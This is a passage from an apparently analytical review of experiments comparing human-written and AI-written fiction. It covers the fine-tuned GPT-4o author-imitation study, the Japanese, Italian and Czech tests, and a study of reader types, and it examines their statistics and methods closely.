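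The human writers chose which authors to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same writers, reports that they were between 25 and 35 years old. All but one had finished an MFA or were working toward one, and nearly all had published in literary magazines. Several have since signed contracts with major publishers. They were much more practiced than the undergraduates and hobbyists in other experiments, but unlike Patricio Pron, they were at the start of their careers.

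In the in-context prompting condition, three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same brief as the writers. Each model wrote one passage per author, and the team paired each human passage with one from a model, which gave 150 pairs.

### Training GPT-4o on an author's books

For the fine-tuning condition, the team used thirty living authors and only GPT-4o, the one model of the three whose maker offered fine-tuning to customers. The procedure had four steps:

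1. The team bought each author's books as e-books and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each excerpt.
3. The team trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's text.
4. Each trained copy received the description of the passage that the human writers had imitated, and wrote its own version. The team had left the original passage out of the training.

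The median cost was $81 per author, which includes generating 100,000 words. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for that many words, though turning the model's raw text into a publishable book would take more human work.

The team also screened and edited the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. When a passage copied phrases from the original or left out part of the content, they generated another. They then used GPT-4o to correct grammar and fix "any other awkward construction/ logical inconsistency". The paper describes no such editing for the human passages, and one that it reprints misspells "fantasizing". Readers may have noticed this small error when choosing the better-written passage.

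### How readers chose

To judge writing quality, readers saw two passages with the same content and picked the better one. To judge style, they also saw the famous author's original and picked the passage closer to it. Nobody told them that a machine had written any of the passages. The original was never one of the choices, because readers might have known it or found it online, so the study can't show how the models compare with Han Kang or Moshfegh themselves.

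Three MFA-trained readers judged each pair, and none judged their own work. General readers also judged the pairs, 19 for each prompted pair and 21 for each fine-tuned pair. They were college graduates born in the United States or Britain, recruited through Prolific. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences. The team excluded people who spent less than thirty seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their explanations.

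Readers were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness when judging quality. Language models usually write coherent and fluent prose, so these instructions may have helped them a little, especially with readers who had no firm criteria of their own.

### What an odds ratio of 0.13 means

The paper reports its main results as odds ratios, where a ratio above 1 favors the AI passages. The shares in the table are converted from these ratios.

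| Question and readers | Prompted models: odds ratio | Prompted models: share of choices won | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: share of choices won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, MFA-trained | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality, general | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, MFA-trained | 0.16 | 28% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Style, general | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The trained readers chose the prompted models' passages 27% of the time, so the human passages won a little under three times as often. The paper describes this as a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing, but that figure is not the ratio of human to AI wins. An eight-to-one ratio would have left the AI with about 11% of the choices.

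The difference comes from how the team set up its statistics. Each choice enters the calculation twice, once for the AI passage and once for the human one. If the AI passage wins a share *p* of the choices, its odds of winning are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the human passage's odds are (1 − *p*) / *p*. Dividing the first by the second gives

OR = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

The odds ratio is therefore the square of the ratio that most people have in mind. Solving for *p* gives

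*p* = √OR / (1 + √OR)

The square root of the unrounded 0.133 is 0.365, and 0.365 / 1.365 ≈ 0.27. The paper's predicted probabilities confirm the formula. For the fine-tuned passages, the paper lists 0.578 among trained readers, where the formula turns 1.87 into 0.58, and 0.699 among general readers, where it turns 5.42 into 0.70. For the prompted passages, the paper lists each model separately, and the three figures for quality among trained readers average 27%.

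The companion paper reports that the trained readers preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases under prompting and the AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. Those figures count pairs, and the winner of each pair is the passage that at least two of the three judges chose. A majority vote magnifies a modest preference. If three judges each had an independent 73% chance of choosing the human passage, at least two of them would do so 82% of the time (0.73³ + 3 × 0.73² × 0.27). So "eight-fold", 83% and 73% can all describe the same readers' opinion of the same passages. The 73% figure is the easiest to compare with other experiments.

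### Prompting against fine-tuning

The prompted models differed widely, which their average does not show. The table gives the share of choices that each model won against the human writers.

| Model | Quality, MFA-trained | Quality, general | Style, MFA-trained | Style, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
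| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

After fine-tuning, trained readers' preference for GPT-4o's passages rose from 19% to 58% for quality and from 32% to 74% for style. The prompted passages covered all fifty authors and the fine-tuned ones only the thirty living authors, but that difference is unlikely to have produced gaps this wide.

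Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well as the human writers on quality without any extra training. Its 43% has a margin of error of 33% to 54%, which includes an even split. A better model with the same prompt could therefore close much of the gap that fine-tuning closed for GPT-4o. The 2025 version of the paper predicted that its results would hold for later models, arguing that models' output had not improved over time. But the three models tested were roughly the same age and still differed enough to cast doubt on that prediction. All three are now obsolete, and it is unknown how trained readers would judge a prompted model from late 2026 on this task.

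Fine-tuning changed general readers' judgments of quality much less. They already preferred prompted GPT-4o's passages to the human ones 62% of the time, and fine-tuning raised that by eight percentage points. It had a larger effect on their judgments of style, where the prompted models had only matched the writers.

### Clichés and other marks of AI style

The team's explanation is that prompted models' prose has recognizable features, such as clichés, which trained readers judge harshly and fine-tuning removes. The team illustrates this with a scene from Tony Tulathimutte's book *Rejection*, in which a man named Kant comes out to everyone he knows by email, braces for disaster and receives a handful of heart emojis.

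All three trained readers preferred a human-written passage to one by prompted GPT-4o, which wrote that the following weeks stretched out "like an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and ended by explaining that this was a hero's journey without a villain. They objected to the similes, and one pointed out that the ending explains what the paragraph has just shown. But all three preferred the fine-tuned model's passage to the same human passage. In the fine-tuned model's version, Kant gets replies that amount to "a turbocharged Like button". The readers praised the voice, which two of them found much stronger than the human writer's.

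To test the explanation on all the passages, the team ran them through two programs for detecting AI text.

| Passages | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted models | 97% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 3% | 0% |

Both programs classified the fine-tuned passages as human-written. Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted passage with a high Pangram score. Going from the lowest score to the highest divided the odds of winning on quality by about 7.5, and this penalty disappeared after fine-tuning.

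Pangram scored nearly every prompted AI passage close to 1 and the human passages close to 0, so the score showed little beyond whether a person or a model wrote the passage. The factor of 7.5 adds little because it is the odds ratio of 0.13 inverted. It shows again that trained readers preferred the human passages, but not whether they disliked marks of AI style or liked something else about the human writing. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged one AI passage out of thirty, so the scores vary too little to show whether a penalty remains.

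Counting clichés is a more direct test. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the possible clichés in each passage, and the team counted only those that two of its researchers, working separately, both accepted. Cliché density is the share of a passage's words that belong to clichés. The team then ran a mediation analysis, the method that Appel's team used for pronouns. For the prompted passages, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3%, which could be due to chance.

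Clichés explain about a sixth of the link, and together with two other measured features of style, they explain only about a quarter. The rest may come from faults that trained readers mentioned but the team did not count, such as overexplaining and a lack of voice.

The general readers' choices also fit the explanation poorly. They didn't reject prompted passages for having high detector scores and, if anything, slightly preferred them. But they also chose the AI's passages more often after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must have done more than remove features they disliked. It may have given the prose a more distinct voice, which general readers enjoy even if they don't mind clichés.

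Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly explained their choices in terms of flow and clarity, often saying that the passage they chose was easier to follow. Trained readers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

### General readers rarely agreed with each other

Agreement (kappa) between the trained readers ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 over the two questions and two conditions, which is good for judgments of fiction. Among general readers it ranged from 0.08 to 0.26, only slightly better than chance.

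A group can have a clear overall preference and still have a kappa close to zero. If every general reader had a 70% chance of choosing the AI passage in any pair, two readers would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two people with that preference would agree equally often by chance, so their kappa would be 0. The low kappas therefore don't cast doubt on the 70%, but they do show that general readers differed about which AI passages were good. One reader's choice is a poor guide to another's, and publishers could not learn much from a handful of test readers.

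The results for general readers also changed a good deal as the sample grew. With 131 readers, the odds ratio for the quality of fine-tuned passages was 2.42, meaning readers chose them 61% of the time. With 516 readers it was 5.42, or 70% of the time. The margins of error of the two estimates do not overlap, so the later recruits probably differed from the earlier ones. In the earlier version, general and trained readers seemed to hold similar views of the fine-tuned passages. In the latest version, the trained readers' results are the same, but general readers favor the passages by a significantly wider margin than trained readers do.

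The paper cites a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 as independent support. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones. That is close to the 57% that prompted models won among general readers, though the quiz takers were self-selected.

### Thirty AI passages

The fine-tuned result comes from thirty AI passages, one for each author, compared with ninety human ones. The team's margins of error account for differences between readers but not between passages. Its original plan, registered before the analysis, would have accounted for both, but the planned statistical model did not run reliably, so the team used a simpler one. The team reports that the two models gave similar estimates whenever the planned one worked.

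Among all readers, most of them general readers, the fine-tuned model's share of the quality choices ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92% for Cheryl Strayed. Its share of the style choices ranged from 18% for Tulathimutte to 98% for Roxane Gay. The amount of training text made no detectable difference. Tulathimutte had published only two books, but the model did well when imitating other authors with little text.

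With only one AI passage per author, we can't tell whether Tulathimutte's style is especially hard to copy or the model produced one poor imitation.

This variation between authors hardly matters for style, where the AI won by a wide margin, but it does matter for the trained readers' verdict on quality. They preferred the fine-tuned passages 58% of the time, and the paper gives an uncertainty range of 52% to 64%. If their verdicts varied between authors about as much as the pooled ones did, allowing for this would widen the range to roughly 51% to 65%. MFA-trained readers probably preferred the fine-tuned passages overall, though narrowly.

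### A scene with the plot supplied

The passages that the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) calls stories are single scenes whose events the brief had already decided. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that plot, character development and structure may not show up at this length. They chose short passages to isolate voice and style, which a writer must sustain in any longer work. That is a fair reason, and the study is good evidence about style, but it is little evidence about whether the fine-tuned model could invent Reva or decide that the narrator should see her in the falling woman.

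The human writers were also imitating other people. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that this suits MFA students, since young writers learn partly by imitation, and note that the writers picked authors they wanted to imitate. But creative writing programs mainly teach students to find their own voice, whereas fine-tuning trained GPT-4o on exactly this task, with hundreds or thousands of examples from the author it was to imitate. A good novelist may also be only fair at imitation. The quality results might have been different if the writers had told the same scenes in their own styles, a condition that would be easy to add.

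The human writers and the model also had different amounts of material. The brief gave both twenty excerpts, and a writer who admired the author had probably read more, but the fine-tuned model had trained on every book by the author that the team could buy, which for Haruki Murakami was 22. This matches the legal question of what happens when a company copies an author's whole output, but it makes the study less useful as a test of writing talent, because part of the AI's advantage comes from the author whose style both sides were imitating.

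Some of the model's wording came from those books too. In the passage imitating Ishiguro, about 10% of the words belonged to phrases that also occur in his work, while the passages imitating five other authors had no such overlap. The team checked every passage against the original scene and replaced any that repeated its wording.

GPT-4o may have seen the original scene before fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data left it out. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models to expand plot summaries into full text, much as Chakrabarty's team did. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books left out of the fine-tuning, which means they had memorized the text earlier. A model that has partly memorized a scene could write a closer imitation without repeating a phrase, and a check for copied wording would miss this. Testing with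 scenes from books published after GPT-4o's original training would avoid the problem.

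## Italian and Japanese stories

Chakrabarty's writers and models all worked in English. Experiments in other languages are fewer and smaller. In one, 58 readers with literary backgrounds ranked ChatGPT-4's Japanese story endings only slightly below those by the original authors. In another, Farrell's library readers slightly preferred ChatGPT-4o's Italian stories to Alberto Moravia's. Both differences could be due to chance.

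### Four endings for each Japanese story

Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, took the first halves of 25 stories by professional and amateur writers, each about 300 to 500 Japanese syllables long. Every story had four possible endings:

1. The author's own text.
2. A zero-shot ending. ChatGPT-4 got the first half and a request to write the rest.
3. An ending from a detailed prompt, which might tell ChatGPT-4 to write as an experienced novelist, to ask questions first or to think step by step. Some prompts also named a genre or required certain words.
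4. An edited ending. The story's author or the research team worked with ChatGPT-4 by selecting, rewriting and adding text. About half of the ending came from the model.

The readers had degrees in Japanese literature or creative writing, or worked as writers or editors. In the summer of 2024, each read all 25 stories and ranked each story's four endings from best to worst. The endings were in random order, and the readers weren't told who had written them. This took 60 to 150 minutes. Someone who finished in an hour had at most 36 seconds for each ending, which probably favored smooth prose over writing that is better on a second reading.

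An ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, and Asano and Bastos added up each reader's points over the 25 stories. The mean rank follows from the average total *T*:

mean rank = (13 − *T*/25) / 3

The edited endings averaged 145.0 points, or 5.8 per story, so their mean rank is (13 − 5.8) / 3 = 2.40.

| Ending | Average total | Mean rank (1 is best) | Share of comparisons won |
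|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, edited by a person | 145.0 | 2.40 | 53% |
| Author's own | 139.6 | 2.47 | 51% |
| ChatGPT-4, detailed prompt | 134.6 | 2.54 | 49% |
| ChatGPT-4, zero-shot | 130.7 | 2.59 | 47% |

Random ranking would give every version a mean rank of 2.5. The last column converts each ranking into pairwise choices, in which an ending beats every version ranked below it. The best and worst versions are only six percentage points apart in that column. In the English imitation study, by contrast, MFA-trained readers preferred the human passages to the prompted models' by 73% to 27%.

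Only the difference between the edited and the zero-shot endings was statistically significant (0.56 standard deviations). The difference between the authors' own endings and the zero-shot ones was borderline. Asano and Bastos conclude that readers reliably ranked zero-shot endings below all the others, which is a stronger claim than these tests support.

The result also depends on whether the analysis treats readers or stories as the sample. The four versions differed significantly overall when readers were the sample (*p* = 0.022), but not quite when stories were (*p* = 0.066). The second test is more useful for generalizing to other stories. Results varied about ten times as much from story to story as between the four kinds of ending.

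The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the human writers. The texts came from longer works, some from early in the plot, so the author's own continuation could seem to skip something important. ChatGPT-4 was given only the excerpt, so it had no wider plot to refer to.

### What the prompt and the editing added

The edited endings scored 14.3 points higher than the zero-shot ones. Endings written with the detailed prompt fell between them, 3.9 points above the zero-shot endings and 10.4 below the edited ones. Neither of these smaller differences was significant alone, so the experiment shows only that the detailed prompt and the editing together helped.

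Two weeks later, seven of the readers discussed the endings in two focus groups. They complained of contradictions, clumsy transitions and formatting errors in the zero-shot endings. The detailed prompts reduced these faults, but ChatGPT-4 sometimes followed the instructions at the expense of the story, and a few endings became unintentionally surreal.

The readers thought the edited endings sounded natural because of their proper names and dialogue, nearly all of which the human editors had rewritten. An author who edits a model's version of their own story can also bring back names and ideas from the original. The edited endings therefore show what ChatGPT-4 can contribute when the author already has a plan for the story.

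Asano and Bastos also report that the edited endings ranked highest for quality and lowest for originality. The rankings support the quality claim, but the originality claim comes from focus groups, whose members called the edited versions polished and "safe" but short on distinctive originality. Nobody scored the endings for originality. The focus groups' view is plausible, since editing tends to remove oddities, but it is the opinion of a few people.

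Asano and Bastos consider the spread of opinion more important than the averages. Readers' totals varied most for the authors' own endings and least for the edited ones. The two researchers interpret this as a sign that human writing divides readers while AI help produces something few people love or hate. But totals would also vary a good deal if readers ranked all 25 sets at random, with a standard deviation of about 17 points and most totals between 104 and 171. The paper reports totals from roughly 106 to 169. That leaves little room for one group who consistently loved the human endings and another who consistently disliked them, though readers may still have disagreed sharply over particular stories.

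The 25 stories include 11 pieces of literary fiction, 10 of entertainment fiction and 4 light novels, a Japanese form of young adult fiction. Asano and Bastos don't report the rankings by genre. One focus group member found the light novels harder to tell apart from AI writing, and another recognized an original by its loud style. The stories and rankings are public, so anyone could calculate the results by genre, but four light novels would be too few to say much about light novels in general.

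### Moravia in a library

Moravia's story in the Italian test was "The Reckless Man", from his *Roman Tales* of 1954. Farrell ran the test in January 2025 at the public library in Mortara, his hometown, and used only the 18 complete sets of scores from 20 volunteers. The table also includes results from a separate test with translators, who scored the same stories from 0 (human) to 10 (machine).

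| Story | Words | Readers' average score (of 10) | Standard deviation | First places | Translators' suspicion of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravia | 1,807 | 6.83 | 1.71 | 6 | 4.78 |
| ChatGPT-4o, set in Asti | 1,626 | 7.33 | 2.32 | 9 | 5.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o, set in Rome | 1,331 | 7.42 | 1.93 | 7 | 4.22 |

Readers praised the humor, the narrator and the characters in Moravia's story, but many found it slow or its language too simple. They called the ChatGPT stories fluent and moving, but also clichéd and moralistic. Moravia's story reminded one reader of the English novelist Nick Hornby, while others guessed that ChatGPT's stories were by Cesare Pavese or Italo Calvino, two famous Italian writers of Moravia's time. Farrell suggests that the imitations may have seemed more stereotypically Italian than Moravia's story.

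ChatGPT had two advantages. Its prompts followed the plot of Moravia's story, so it didn't have to invent one. Farrell also picked ChatGPT's two stories from a larger set because translation students in an earlier test had most often mistaken them for human work. If readers like stories that seem human, as he suspects, they were probably better than ChatGPT's usual output.

The prompt for the Rome story, the readers' favorite on average, told ChatGPT to avoid common faults of machine text, such as repetition and sentences of uniform length. The other prompt asked for the style of the crime writer Giorgio Faletti. Each prompt produced only one story, so it is impossible to tell whether the instruction to avoid these faults helped.

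### What eighteen readers can show

The Rome story's lead over Moravia is 0.59 points. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the standard error of that lead is

√((1.71² + 1.93²) / 18) ≈ 0.61

ChatGPT's lead is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Among readers like these, the true difference could range from about 0.7 points in Moravia's favor to 1.9 points in ChatGPT's. The uncertainty would be somewhat smaller if some readers tended to score everything high and others low, but calculating that would require the individual scores. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.59 points would need about 150 readers.

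The first places are even less informative. Farrell allowed ties, so the 18 readers awarded 22 first places. An even split would give each of the three stories 7.3, and Moravia's got 6. ChatGPT wrote two of the three, so AI would normally get most of the first places even if readers had no preference.

Eighteen readers are enough to rule out a very large gap. Patricio Pron led GPT-4 on creativity by about 1.4 standard deviations, and a lead of that size would have put Moravia more than two points ahead. The volunteers clearly didn't see such a difference. But this was only one Moravia story, from 1954, and its old-fashioned words and slow pace may have lost him points that a living author would have kept.

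Some of the volunteers also knew Farrell, and he believes that two knew about his research on AI text. One of the two was the French teacher who identified both ChatGPT stories.

### Sixty-eight translators

A month earlier, in December 2024, Farrell asked 69 professional translators in Milan to read the same three stories and judge whether a machine had written each one. He gave them no training and told them that any number of the stories, from none to all, could be by AI. *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (Farrell, 2026) reports the results for the 68 who scored all three.

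Eleven translators clearly and correctly separated Moravia's story from ChatGPT's two, scoring his below 5 and both of ChatGPT's above 5, with a gap of at least four points. Nine did the opposite, so the 20 who saw a clear difference were right at a rate close to chance. The other 48 did not clearly separate the stories.

Farrell argues that the eleven used skill, because the chance of at least eleven correct answers by guessing is only 2.5%. This assumes that a guesser thinks zero, one, two and three human stories equally likely, which gives a 1 in 12 chance of a perfect answer. If guessers instead assumed that at least one story was human, each would have a 1 in 9 chance, and the probability of at least eleven correct answers would rise to 13%. Farrell gives both figures, and the second makes the evidence for skill rather weak.

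The translators often cited the same features to support opposite conclusions. Thirty gave Moravia's story a score of 3 or less and 27 gave it 7 or more. Some of those who gave it 7 or more pointed to bad grammar, which Moravia probably used on purpose to suggest his characters' background. Some translators saw unusual words such as *paltò*, an old word for a coat, as human creativity, while others saw them as machine errors. Translators who thought a person had written ChatGPT's stories often mentioned fluency and correct grammar.

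The most useful clues were specific to Italian. Italian speakers normally omit "his" or "her" before a part of the body when the owner is obvious, so a character raises "the hand". ChatGPT-4o used more possessives than a native writer would. It also used words such as *casuale* and *sfida* where an English writer would use "casual" and "challenge" but an Italian writer would choose other words. In one story, a man knocks on a door and the doorbell rings, which would be just as odd in English. Only two of the translators noticed.

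Farrell offers three explanations for the English influence. ChatGPT learned mostly from English text, and about 93% of the words in the training data of GPT-3, an earlier model, were English. Some of its Italian training text may have been machine-translated. Farrell also wrote his prompts in English. Translating the prompts into Italian would be an easy way to test the third explanation.

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), a more detailed prompt made machine-written Italian news articles harder to recognize. After about a hundred examples, though, the annotators noticed that the model rarely used the passive voice, which is more common in Italian than in English. So a better prompt can hide the obvious signs of machine writing but leave habits that native readers notice only after many examples.

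### Editing and prompting in the Czech contests

*Lessons Learned from Organizing a Literary Competition of Short Stories* (Rosa, Liegertová and Linc, 2026) describes three annual rounds of a Czech contest in which entrants wrote stories of two or three pages with AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. Six or seven librarians, writers and AI specialists ranked the stories each year. They knew that AI had contributed but not how much or in what way. The contest included no purely human stories, so it compares only ways of working with AI.

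| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Science fiction, fantasy or horror | Detective story or thriller | Story by an invented author |
| Entrants | 74 | 23 | 53 |
| Correlation between a smaller AI share and a better rank | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Correlation between a more complex method and the judges' score | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

In 2023, stories with no human contribution all came last. In 2025 they placed around 30th of 53 on average, and the best came 11th. The advantage of elaborate prompting also nearly disappeared in 2025, which would be consistent with models doing well with a simple request. But the organizers changed the task every year. In 2025 everyone had to invent an author before writing, which pushed even entrants who made little effort toward a more detailed prompt. Rosa's team measured complexity only roughly, by the length of each entrant's own report, and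 the entrants estimated the AI shares themselves.

Entrants who let the model write freely and then corrected its text by hand often got poor results, because they usually started from a weak draft and their changes could make the style uneven. Rosa and colleagues found that telling the model what to revise tended to work better. Exceptions included the 2025 winner, Markéta Fryaufová, who started with ChatGPT's text, edited it herself and refined it over 70 exchanges. She estimated the AI's share at 40%.

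This seems to conflict with the Japanese result, in which edited endings ranked highest. The editors' experience may explain the difference. In the Japanese experiment, the editors were largely experienced writers working on their own stories. In the Czech contest, 86% of the entrants who described their writing experience in 2024 and 2025 were beginners or had none. But literary experience didn't predict success in the Czech contest, and the few experienced writers tended to struggle with the tools. Giving the same drafts to experienced and inexperienced editors would test the explanation directly.

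The Czech stories were also repetitive. In more than ten of the 2023 entries, a group of young people find an abandoned house in a dark forest and meet a mysterious figure inside. The words "dark" or "darkness" appeared in 61% of that year's stories.

### Contests in other languages

The largest blind contest outside English and Spanish is the German one by Appel and colleagues. Readers enjoyed the students' stories and GPT-3.5's equally, and were about equally inclined to think a professional had written them (3.34 out of 7 for the students' stories and 3.28 for GPT-3.5's).

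We found no comparable contest in Chinese or Korean, with complete stories by people and models and blind human judges. Asano and Bastos describe "The Land of Machine Memory", which won a Chinese national competition that allowed AI. Its author used 66 prompts to get 40,000 characters of text from a model and kept 5,900, about 15%. Because the author selected so heavily, the win doesn't show how an unselected story by the same model would have done.

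### Why a language gap is hard to measure

The existing contests can't show whether a model that learned mostly from English writes worse fiction in Italian or Japanese, because they differ in language and in almost everything else.

| | German | Italian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 100 undergraduates | Alberto Moravia, in 1954 | Professionals and amateurs, some with minor awards |
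| Model | GPT-3.5, 2023 | ChatGPT-4o, 2024 | ChatGPT-4, 2024 |
| Judges | 380 lay readers | 18 library visitors | 58 readers with literary backgrounds |
| Length | Up to 400 words | 1,331 to 1,807 words | Second halves of short excerpts |
| Result | Equal enjoyment, students' stories more absorbing | ChatGPT ahead by 0.5 to 0.6 points of 10, within chance | Author's ending 0.12 of a rank ahead of zero-shot, borderline |

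Taken at face value, these results would mean that ChatGPT writes best in Italian, which nobody should believe on this evidence.

The first difficulty in comparing languages is that the human writers may differ in skill. Suppose readers would give a model's stories an average of 6.0 out of 10 in both English and Czech, while the human stories average 6.2 in English and 7.0 in Czech. The model then trails by 0.2 points in English and 1.0 in Czech, even though it writes equally well in both. A contest that can recruit only students in one country and prize-winners in another will produce this kind of gap. Matching the writers by age or education helps only a little, since literary training and the market for short stories differ between countries.

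Judges cause a similar problem. In the Pron contest, two panels scored the same Spanish texts quite differently. Bilingual judges would remove some of this difference, but few people read fiction equally well in two languages, and those who do are unlikely to be typical readers in either one.

Literary norms also differ, and a scale from 1 to 10 has no fixed meaning across them. The Japanese focus groups valued emotion that the text only implies. Their example was *jyanshi*, a word for a professional mahjong player, which a human author had used with contempt. A reader has to know the word's associations to notice the insult. ChatGPT-4's prose, by contrast, tended to be more positive. Light novels have no exact English equivalent, so an experimenter can't simply use the same genres in both languages.

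An experiment could test whether a model writes worse in Italian than in English without comparing writers across languages. The model writes one set of stories in Italian and another in English from the same prompts, and a professional translates the English set into Italian. Italian readers then choose between the two versions of each story without knowing which was translated. If they prefer the translations, the model probably writes worse in Italian. The translator might improve the English stories, so the experiment would also need a set of Italian stories that an editor had polished for about as long. The Czech contest allowed entrants to write in English and translate by machine, but Rosa's team doesn't compare those stories with the ones written in Czech.

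## Why the studies disagree

The German, Italian and Japanese contests, like the English ones, differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of language. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco and colleagues argue that the disagreement among the studies comes mostly from real differences in what readers value rather than from the quality of the texts.

One study pooled five public datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 judges. Four of the datasets come from BART's film synopses, the comic duel, the Pron contest and the *New Yorker* experiment. The fifth, HANNA, supplies 1,056 of the stories. People wrote 96 of those, and ten older systems, such as GPT-2, wrote the rest. Online crowdworkers rated the HANNA stories.

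### A separate model for each reader

The method has six steps:

1. A program measures 17 features of every story, such as average sentence length, how deeply clauses nest, how positive the tone is and how many kinds of rhetorical device appear.
2. The team adds up each judge's scores for a story and rescales the totals, so that the judge's lowest total becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Totals of 20, 30 and 40 become 0, 0.5 and 1.
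3. For every two stories that a judge scored differently, the team records which one the judge preferred and how far apart the two are on each feature.
4. A random forest, a program in which many simple decision trees vote, learns to predict that judge's preferences from the differences.
5. The team calculates how much each feature helped the forest, which gives 17 numbers per judge.
6. A clustering program sorts the judges into two groups with similar numbers. It has no information about who is an expert.

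The team also counted how often judges preferred the AI text. There is no figure for HANNA.

| Dataset | Judges in the reanalysis | Share of choices favoring AI |
|---|---|---|
| Film synopses by BART | 68 business students | 57.59% |
| Comic duel | 10 creative writing students | 22.95% |
| Pron contest | 6 literary experts | 13.12% |
| *New Yorker* stories | 7 critics and writers | 2.16% |

The figure for the comic duel looks odd because the reanalysis pools all twelve models, most of them much weaker than GPT-4, which outscored the students by 80 to 70. The *New Yorker* figure likewise includes GPT-3.5, which passed only 9% of the tests.

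### What the two groups reward

Most judges of the synopses and the HANNA stories fell into one group, and most judges of Pron and the *New Yorker* stories fell into the other. The creative writing students were split between the two.

In the mostly lay group, the best predictors of a judge's choices were sentence length, clause nesting, vocabulary variety and readability. Marco's team calls these readers surface-focused and thinks they like elaborate sentences that are still easy to follow. In the mostly expert group, which the team calls holistic, the best predictors included the spread of topics, variation in sentence length, the range of rhetorical devices and the tone. The texts experts preferred were less cheerful. Pron's average tone score was 0.05 and GPT-4's was 0.78.

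If this is right, the same fluent and upbeat story can please one group and bore the other, and the studies conflict because they recruited different groups.

### Groups of readers or groups of datasets

No judge rated stories from more than one dataset, and each dataset has its own kind of judge, story and scale. The two groups of readers may therefore partly reflect differences between the datasets rather than between the readers. If Pron's judges preferred his texts only for their humor, which none of the 17 features measures, a random forest could still predict their choices well from tone alone, because his texts are also far less cheerful than GPT-4's. Tone would then appear to matter to these judges even though it didn't.

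The split among the creative writing students is the only clear sign of both types of reader within one dataset. But each student read only thirteen stories, fewer than the number of features. A forest trained on so few stories can easily fit chance patterns in them, which could spread the students between the groups.

The numbers from step 5 also don't show whether a judge wants more or less of a feature. The team inferred the direction from average values, which sometimes conflict. Experts preferred both Pron's texts and the *New Yorker* stories to GPT-4's, but sentence length varies more in Pron's texts than in GPT-4's (a standard deviation of 24.5 words or word pieces against 16.9) and less in the *New Yorker* stories than in GPT-4's (11.0 against 15.1).

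Some of the measurements are also doubtful. The vocabulary score divides a text's length by a count, so it can't be negative, yet the average is −646 for the human synopses and −239 for BART's. The claim that lay readers reward varied vocabulary rests partly on those two numbers. The measure of predictability is a sum over the whole text, not an average, so it depends on length. The paper describes its stories as English, though Pron wrote in Spanish. Its readability formula counts words of three or more syllables, which are more common in Spanish.

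Most of the features describe the surface of a text. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, a news report on *StoryScope*, mentions ChatGPT's many dream sequences and Gemini's repeated descriptions of characters. A reader could tire of either even if sentence length and clause depth stayed the same. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and that only an experiment that changes one feature and holds the others constant could show what causes a preference.

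### Two kinds of reader, one set of passages

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* gives better evidence that readers matter, because MFA-trained readers and general readers judged the same pairs of passages. MFA-trained readers chose the prompted models' passages for quality 27% of the time, compared with 57% for general readers. Both groups also answered the same question, so the 30-point gap must come from the readers or from how they worked.

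The trained and general readers differed in more than training. The trained readers earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the trained readers may have read more carefully. They had also written the human passages, so they knew from experience what the task required.

But a gap of this size can't explain the whole conflict. Trained readers still chose the AI 27% of the time, well above the 13% in the Pron contest and the 2% for the *New Yorker* stories. Older models, stronger human writers and longer texts could all have contributed to the remaining difference.

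Individual readers also differ. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people chose between stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and stories by models that answer directly. The reasoning models' stories got 55.2% of the 420 votes, but one reader chose them 80% of the time and another only 36.7%. If each reader cast 60 votes and all seven had the same taste, most of them would have chosen the reasoning models' stories between about 42% and 68% of the time. These two readers probably had different tastes, but seven people are too few to sort into types.

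### Contest winners judged by lay readers

Skilled human writers and expert judges usually appear in the same experiments. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, separated them by asking lay readers to judge ten winning stories of about 500 words each from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story of the same length from the premise alone. The 101 readers, recruited through Prolific, were not told who had written the stories.

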